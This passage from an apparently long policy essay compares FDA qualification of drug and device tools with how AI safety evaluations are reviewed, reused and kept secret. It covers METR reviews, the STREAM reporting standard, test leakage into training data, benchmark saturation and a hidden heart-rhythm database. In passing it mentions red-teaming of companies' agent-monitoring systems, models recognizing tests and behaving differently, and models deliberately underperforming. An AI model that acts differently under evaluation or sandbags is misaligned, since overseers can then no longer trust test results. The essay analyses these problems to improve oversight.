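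The same name can also cover different tests. For some of its safety assessments, OpenAI rewrote LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols as open-ended ones. Open-ended answers are harder to guess, so the change may well have improved the test, but the scores can't be compared directly with multiple-choice scores. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index raises a similar problem. AI developers don't have to show that their version of a test performs as well as the original, whereas drug companies do when they change the test used to measure a qualified biomarker.

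Outside evaluators can make results more comparable by using the same methods at different companies. METR's *Updates* list an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking each company's system for monitoring its AI agents. Someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research joined them at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both systems.

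METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has gone furthest toward a common procedure. In this pilot, METR assessed the risks of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. A shared exercise makes it easier to see whether one company has weaker evidence than the others. The companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted it, so competing developers can sometimes tolerate a fairly open review.

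Even so, the companies took part voluntarily, and METR's approval would not bind any government. METR's work is better described as a series of product-specific reviews that may come to set a precedent.

METR has also advised on a test before a developer relied on its results. In 2025 it reviewed the methodology of OpenAI's risk experiments on the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, and published its recommendations with OpenAI's follow-up. This resembles the advice a drug company gets before phase 3, except that METR's advice is public.

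### STREAM and guidance on measurement

To reuse an evaluation, people need to know how the developer carried it out. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting how developers test whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and other organizations.

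STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test addresses, and what results would rule it in or out |
| Construction and grading | The number of questions, and how the graders worked |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the developer tested, and how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability |
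| Model performance | Average and best scores, with their uncertainty |
| Baseline | How people performed on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind |

Not all 28 criteria apply to every test. For example, some concern human graders and others concern automated ones.

Elicitation is particularly important when a developer wants to show that a model is safe. A low score may mean that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or only that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. A drug company faces a milder version of this problem when it tests a drug at too low a dose.

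STREAM's criteria would have exposed some of the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's February survey, such as the small sample, but they apply only to chemical and biological benchmarks. They also assess how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is. A company could meet every criterion with a benchmark that predicts nothing about real attacks, and so have a worse test than a company that keeps its details secret.

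No one rejects a risk report for failing to follow STREAM, so reports can differ widely in how much they disclose. Developers also have a legitimate reason to leave out some details, since sample questions about weapons could help people who want to cause harm. STREAM therefore resembles the FDA's guidance on what a qualification package should contain, rather than precedent or qualification itself, but no agency receives the package.

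Standards bodies have offered broader advice. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, drafted guidance on managing the risk of people misusing powerful models. METR asked NIST to say more about elicitation and testing safeguards. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on good practice for running automated benchmarks of language models. Such guidance could make evaluations more reliable and easier to compare, but it is voluntary, and developers must still decide for themselves which benchmark supports which claim about risk.

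### Where the drug categories fit badly

The FDA accepts a biomarker for a particular use, whereas reviewers of AI risk reports mostly judge a whole argument. METR agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, so another developer can't infer from that agreement that METR would trust any one of Anthropic's tests.

AI evaluations can also stop being useful quickly. Developers often use them to show that a model can't do something dangerous, which works only while models fail the test. Once models pass, the test can no longer show that they are safe, and it may not show that they are dangerous either. By contrast, a safety biomarker such as glutamate dehydrogenase stays useful however many new drugs companies develop.

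A model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a blood sample does not change because a laboratory is examining it. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and acknowledges that its models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes. An alignment test that worked well on one model could therefore give falsely reassuring results on a later model that is better at recognizing tests, even if the developer ran it the same way.

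## Whether AI evaluations will stay inside each developer's safety case

Most new drug development tools gain acceptance one drug at a time, and there are good reasons to expect AI evaluations to gain acceptance one safety case at a time. A test's result depends on the model, the tools the tester gives it, and how hard the tester tries to bring out its abilities. The developer often pays for the testing and keeps the data. Publishing a test can spoil it, because later models may be trained on the questions. Models may also outgrow a test before a public body finishes judging it.

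This prediction is an inference from the drug record. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) compare the two fields in detail, but they ask whether governments should license AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. They conclude that a simple copy of drug approval would fit the most advanced AI poorly, because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and many organizations build and use a model. These problems would also make it harder to write a context of use for a test.

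### What carries over from one model to the next

Even a single model can give different results on the same test. The research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics questions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems through the web app and six through Epoch's own testing software, for a total of eight different problems. Each run scored 13 percent, but 17 percent is probably the better measure of what the model can do.

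The gap can be much wider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a model announcement from September 2026, reports a score of 99.9 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the announcement, contrasts this with the 63 percent that the benchmark's evaluators found. A difference that large suggests OpenAI and the evaluators ran the model under different conditions.

Outside testers often have less access to a model, and less time to test it, than its developer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many can only send a model prompts and read its answers, and that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model refuses a dangerous request, a tester with only this access may not be able to tell whether the model could have complied.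 Testers who can examine the model's internal workings or train it further are less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

Someone therefore has to test each new model properly. But drug companies also have to take new measurements for each drug. The qualification of total kidney volume, for example, lets them reuse its link with later decline in kidney function, but they still have to scan their own patients. The AI equivalent would be an agreement that a given score, obtained with a given amount of effort, supports a given conclusion about risk.

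Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside testers, which differ in how much of the model testers can examine and how much the developer tells them about it. They meant the levels to clarify discussions between developers, evaluators and governments. A public body could also specify one of them in a test's context of use, along with the tools and the number of attempts the tester must allow. This would make it clear when a developer had tested too weakly for the result to count.

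A score may still not support the same conclusion after the model changes. This is a serious problem for alignment tests, because a newer model may be better at recognizing them. It is less serious for tests of virology knowledge, although a model could deliberately underperform on those too. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) argues that scores for broad qualities such as "reasoning" may have no stable relationship to what happens when an organization uses the model. It recommends that evaluators define what matters in a particular setting before choosing a test. This supports a narrow context of use, which the FDA also requires, and a test could still be publicly accepted within that context.

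### Who pays for a test and who can see it

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. A rival developer might reasonably object if OpenAI cited a score on a test it had mostly seen.

The access doesn't appear to have helped GPT-5 Pro, which solved five of the 20 problems that OpenAI could not see (25 percent) and three of the others (11 percent). These numbers are small. Epoch could make the comparison only because it had withheld some problems from OpenAI.

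More often, the developer's advantage is the data needed to interpret a test. To learn how scores relate to real danger, researchers would have to compare scores from many models with what people managed to do with those models. Each developer has the usage records for its own models and little reason to give them to competitors, a difficulty the bone density researchers also had to overcome. So developers may well share tests but keep the evidence about what the results mean in their own files.

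Paying an outsider to do the testing helps only partly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them. Some evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, covering access to models, payment that depends on the result, and when evaluators should step aside.

### Tests that leak into training data

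Publishing the questions and answers of an AI test can change later models, whereas publishing a blood test doesn't change anyone's blood. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so a later model may do well by remembering the answers, even if nobody meant to cheat.

OpenAI acknowledged this risk when it tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can use known software flaws to run its own code. Those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, so OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark covering June to August 2026. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original and 39 percent on a version without the historical flaws. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

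Congress would make this worse if it copied for AI the US drug law that requires the FDA to publish requestors' data. The government might then publish a test's answers while deciding whether to trust the test. A qualification program for AI evaluations would need different disclosure rules.

### FrontierMath and the speed of aging

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). After 14 months, the test was nearly useless for comparing the best models.

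AIM-NASH, software for reading liver biopsies, took about five years to qualify in the United States. Even the FDA's targets for its three reviews add up to 19 months. If Epoch had applied for qualification the day it launched Tier 4, and needed no time to prepare evidence between reviews, models would still have saturated the test five months before the decision was due.

This comparison exaggerates the problem for safety tests. Epoch's mathematicians wrote problems at the limit of what experts could solve, to track models' progress. Once models could solve nearly all of them, there was little left to track. A test of whether safeguards stop people from getting weapon instructions is different, because developers want every model to do well on it. Even if ten models in a row get a perfect score, it is important to know if an eleventh does badly. The test would still need new attacks from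 time to time, since attackers learn new methods.

Tests of dangerous abilities are more like FrontierMath, since they are reassuring only while models fail them. But the developer needs such a test to stay valid only until a model passes it, and then has to rely on safeguards. Fourteen months might be enough if the public body had approved the test at the start, but would be far too short if approval took five years.

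A public body could also approve the method for producing a test and let the owner replace the questions. Reviewers would then have to check that the new questions were about as difficult as the old ones and measured the same ability, which is less work than reviewing a whole new test. This would help against leaks and saturation, although no method can produce harder questions forever.

### Few developers and many models

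Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Carpenter (2024) argues in a preliminary draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that FDA-style approval is more feasible when there are fewer producers. The same should apply to a shared testing program, because five companies can negotiate over a test more easily than fifty and can see which of them is refusing to pay.

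Each developer can also use a test on many models, whereas each company in the invented drug example needed its tool only once. An AI developer that releases several models a year might recover the cost of a test without help from its rivals.

But this only explains why a developer would pay for a good test, which it could still keep private and reuse in its own safety cases. Public acceptance would help mainly if customers, regulators or insurers distrusted private tests, or if developers wanted to stop arguing with each reviewer about the same method.

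Independent evaluators have a stronger reason to want public acceptance. An evaluator that works with several developers can spread the cost of a test over all of them, and official backing would make its results more valuable. PathAI was in this position when it took AIM-NASH through qualification. Public institutes have even less reason to keep a test to themselves, since they don't compete with anyone and taxpayers have already paid for it. They would still have to keep the test questions from developers.

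### A qualified test with secret contents

The FDA has already qualified a test of this kind for medical devices. Hospital monitors use algorithms to detect dangerous heart rhythms and sound an alarm. Up to 90 percent of the alarms for the most critical rhythms are false, so nurses can become slow to respond. Device makers had been testing new algorithms on three collections of heart recordings from the mid-1970s. These had been public for decades, so a company could have trained its algorithm on the same recordings.

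The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) built a replacement, the Lethal Arrhythmia Database, and kept it secret. It contains 19 months of recordings from 5,319 intensive care patients, according to the FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification*. Existing algorithms first picked out possible events. For ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, three nurse scientists then reviewed each one. If they disagreed, a fourth reviewed it, and a team of two engineers and a cardiologist settled any remaining disputes.

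A company that wants to use the database sends UCSF its algorithm as a program that UCSF can run. Under the procedure in UCSF's *LAD FAQ*, university staff run the program on every recording, compare its alarms with the experts' judgments, and send back a report. The company pays a fee and never sees the recordings used in the test. UCSF deletes the program afterward, so both the recordings and the algorithm are fairly safe from disclosure.

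The FDA qualified the database through its device program on March 28, 2024, less than six months after the submission date in its summary. UCSF had done most of the work before then, so that period doesn't cover the whole project. But it shows that a regulator can review such a test much faster than the FDA reviewed AIM-NASH.

According to the FDA's *Medical Device Development Tools (MDDT)*, companies can rely on a qualified device tool without showing again that it is suitable for the same use. But the tool may not provide all the evidence a product needs. The FDA warns that a UCSF report may not be enough on its own, and that companies may need more data for algorithms based on machine learning, for example.

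The database also has weaknesses that outsiders can't examine. It contains 6,568 episodes of ventricular tachycardia but only 32 of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Missing one of those 32 lowers an algorithm's detection rate for fibrillation by about three percentage points. UCSF also estimates that its reviewers missed up to 400 episodes of tachycardia, because they looked mainly at events that older algorithms had flagged. If a better algorithm found one of the missed episodes, it would be counted as a false alarm. UCSF says it checks the database regularly and tells the FDA about corrections.

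Something similar could happen with a secret AI test if the model is better than the people or software that wrote the answer key. Developers couldn't see the questions, so they would have to trust the test's owner to investigate their complaints.

Keeping both sides' secrets would also be harder with a frontier model. An alarm algorithm is a small program that a company can send to a university, but a frontier model is one of its developer's most valuable possessions, and the developer would not want copies at every testing organization. If the tester instead sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer could record them, although contracts can forbid this. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves, protected computing environments that could let two parties run a test without revealing their secrets to each other, but these still need to become more efficient for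 very large computations.

Keeping questions secret doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Dave and colleagues compared public and partly hidden benchmarks in a simulated market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 customer groups. Hiding questions brought scores closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened the gap on a few where the hidden questions rewarded abilities that customers cared less about. The result depends on many assumptions about how companies and customers behave, and the researchers present it as a source of hypotheses. It is still a good reason to ask a secret test's owner for evidence of what the questions measure.

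### The pathology dataset that was meant to be qualified

Another attempt to qualify a test for medical AI began inside the FDA. *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen and colleagues, 2020) described a project by the agency's device scientists, doctors, academics and companies to build a public set of breast cancer images that any developer could use to test its software. The group wanted to have the set qualified through the device program and hoped that others would copy its approach.

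The software would estimate how densely immune cells fill the connective tissue around a tumor, a measure that helps predict how long patients with some breast cancers will live. Pathologists make this estimate by eye, so the project needed their judgments to check the software against. The pilot study used 64 slides from one hospital, with ten regions marked on each.

In the pilot, too many of the regions had few immune cells, and the hospital had provided no information about the patients' age, race or stage of cancer. The pathologists also disagreed a good deal, and the test has to allow for that because software that gives a different answer from one pathologist may match another. The pilot ran from February 2020 to May 2021, and the main study started in June 2023, according to *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*. *Prioritizing cases from a multi-institutional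 cohort for a dataset of pathologist annotations* describes how the team then collected slides from several institutions. The team still planned to apply for qualification.

On May 1, 2026, the FDA published the pilot data, with 7,898 estimates, in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, which lists tools that its device scientists have developed. The entry recommends the data for developing statistical methods and warns that the pathologists' answers vary widely. It also says the team will share the final dataset as another regulatory science tool. The project's website describes the goal in nearly the same words but says the team is pursuing qualification.

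The FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* states that the agency has not qualified these tools or evaluated whether they suit any particular use. A company can use the dataset, but it would have to persuade reviewers that the results are meaningful.

| | Heart rhythm database | Pathology dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it | A university | FDA scientists and outside partners |
| What the experts judged | Whether a dangerous rhythm occurred | How densely immune cells fill the tissue |
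| Who can see the data | Only UCSF | Anyone can get the pilot annotations, and can request the images |
| Status | Qualified in 2024 | Pilot data published without qualification in 2026 |

The dataset is not on the FDA's list of 21 qualified device tools, which includes another digital pathology tool from February 2026. The FDA has not announced that it refused the dataset, and the team could still apply when the main study is finished. The new wording suggests that the team has dropped the plan or at least put it aside, but the catalog entry gives no reason.

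Disagreement among pathologists is a more likely cause of the delay than the usual commercial reasons. Public scientists and volunteers did the work, and they wanted to share it and had no product to protect. The team may also have decided that publishing the data was easier than qualifying it and nearly as useful.

The plan to make the dataset a public resource also made it difficult to keep the validation data from developers. Dudgeon and colleagues wrote that developers should not see this data before their software is tested, since they could train the software to pass. Publishing the pilot data does little harm, because it is for developing methods, but the final dataset will need some protection if companies are to use it as an independent test. UCSF avoided this problem by sharing only results.

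Public AI institutes could easily end up in the same position. They can release tests for everyone to use without saying which decisions the results support. Developers would save some work, but each would still have to defend the test in its own safety case.

### No single reviewer sees every case

Tala Fakhouri had seen many drug companies' submissions at the FDA, so she could say that the companies kept making the same errors. Nobody is in a position to say this about all the leading AI developers, which may be the most important difference between the two fields.

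An FDA reviewer who learns from one company's confidential file that a cutoff is unreliable can ask the next company harder questions without revealing why. Over time, this experience can become guidance or accepted precedent. Separate decisions about AI tests may not accumulate in this way. If one evaluator accepts a test at OpenAI and another rejects it at Anthropic, neither may ever learn of the other's decision. AI evaluation could therefore end up more fragmented than drug development, with no qualification and very little precedent.

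The FDA's institutional memory is far from perfect, and two of its centers disagreed over the Hunter syndrome drugs. But both centers belong to one agency, and people could compare their decisions and appeal them.

Evaluators that work with several developers partly fill the gap. METR has reviewed evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and has probably learned things at one company that help it judge another. Charnock and colleagues see this mainly as a risk, because evaluators might accidentally carry trade secrets between competitors. They suggest measures such as confidentiality agreements and limiting each evaluator to the information needed for the job. These precautions are sensible, but strict versions would prevent evaluators from building up the experience that makes them useful across companies. Evaluators could share lessons about test methods while keeping details of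 the models confidential.

The evaluators' weak bargaining position is harder to fix. Carpenter and Ezell explain that drug companies want to stay on good terms with the FDA because their future profits depend on its approval of their next drugs. In AI, the pressure can run the other way, because a developer can usually choose its evaluators and may not invite back one that asks for too much. This is an inference from how the arrangements work, and METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that evaluators don't always give in.

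The European Commission could become a better substitute, because it receives reports from several developers and has legal powers over them. If its staff compare how different developers use the same test, they could build the kind of knowledge FDA reviewers have. They would need to publish some of what they learn, or only the Commission would benefit. Developers could also monitor one another, which Carpenter suggests in his draft may make up much of AI regulation. They have the expertise, but each has a commercial interest in finding fault with its rivals' tests.

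### What would tell the outcomes apart

It should become clear over the next few years whether AI evaluations will stay inside each developer's safety case. How reviewers justify their decisions will be better evidence than how widely a test is used, because developers can all use the same benchmark and still have to argue separately about what it shows.

| Outcome | What people would see |
|---|---|
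| Every safety case stands alone | Reviewers judge the same test from the beginning at each developer and don't refer to earlier reviews |
| Tests become public but nobody vouches for them | Institutes release tests and developers use them, without any official statement of what a result is enough to support |
| Evaluators create precedent | A reviewer relies on a test at one developer because of how well it worked at another, and explains the limits of the comparison |
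| A public body qualifies tests | An official decision names a test, the models and the decision it covers, and how thorough the testing must be, and any developer may rely on it |

Work already under way could give some early signs. Transluce's findings about OpenAI's tests would begin to set a precedent if other developers changed their tests because of them, or if those developers' reviewers cited them. A European standard would be close to qualification if it named particular tests and their uses, but not if it only required "state of the art" testing.

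Precedent among a few evaluators currently looks more likely than formal qualification, mainly because it doesn't need a new law or an agency with enough staff. Precedent will develop slowly if evaluators can't publish their reasons. Qualification is most plausible for a narrow test that a public institute owns and runs, with secret questions that it replaces regularly. Safeguard tests would be a good place to start, because they stay useful as models improve. Alignment tests are the least promising for now, because a regulator would have to be confident that the next model won't recognize the test and behave differently.
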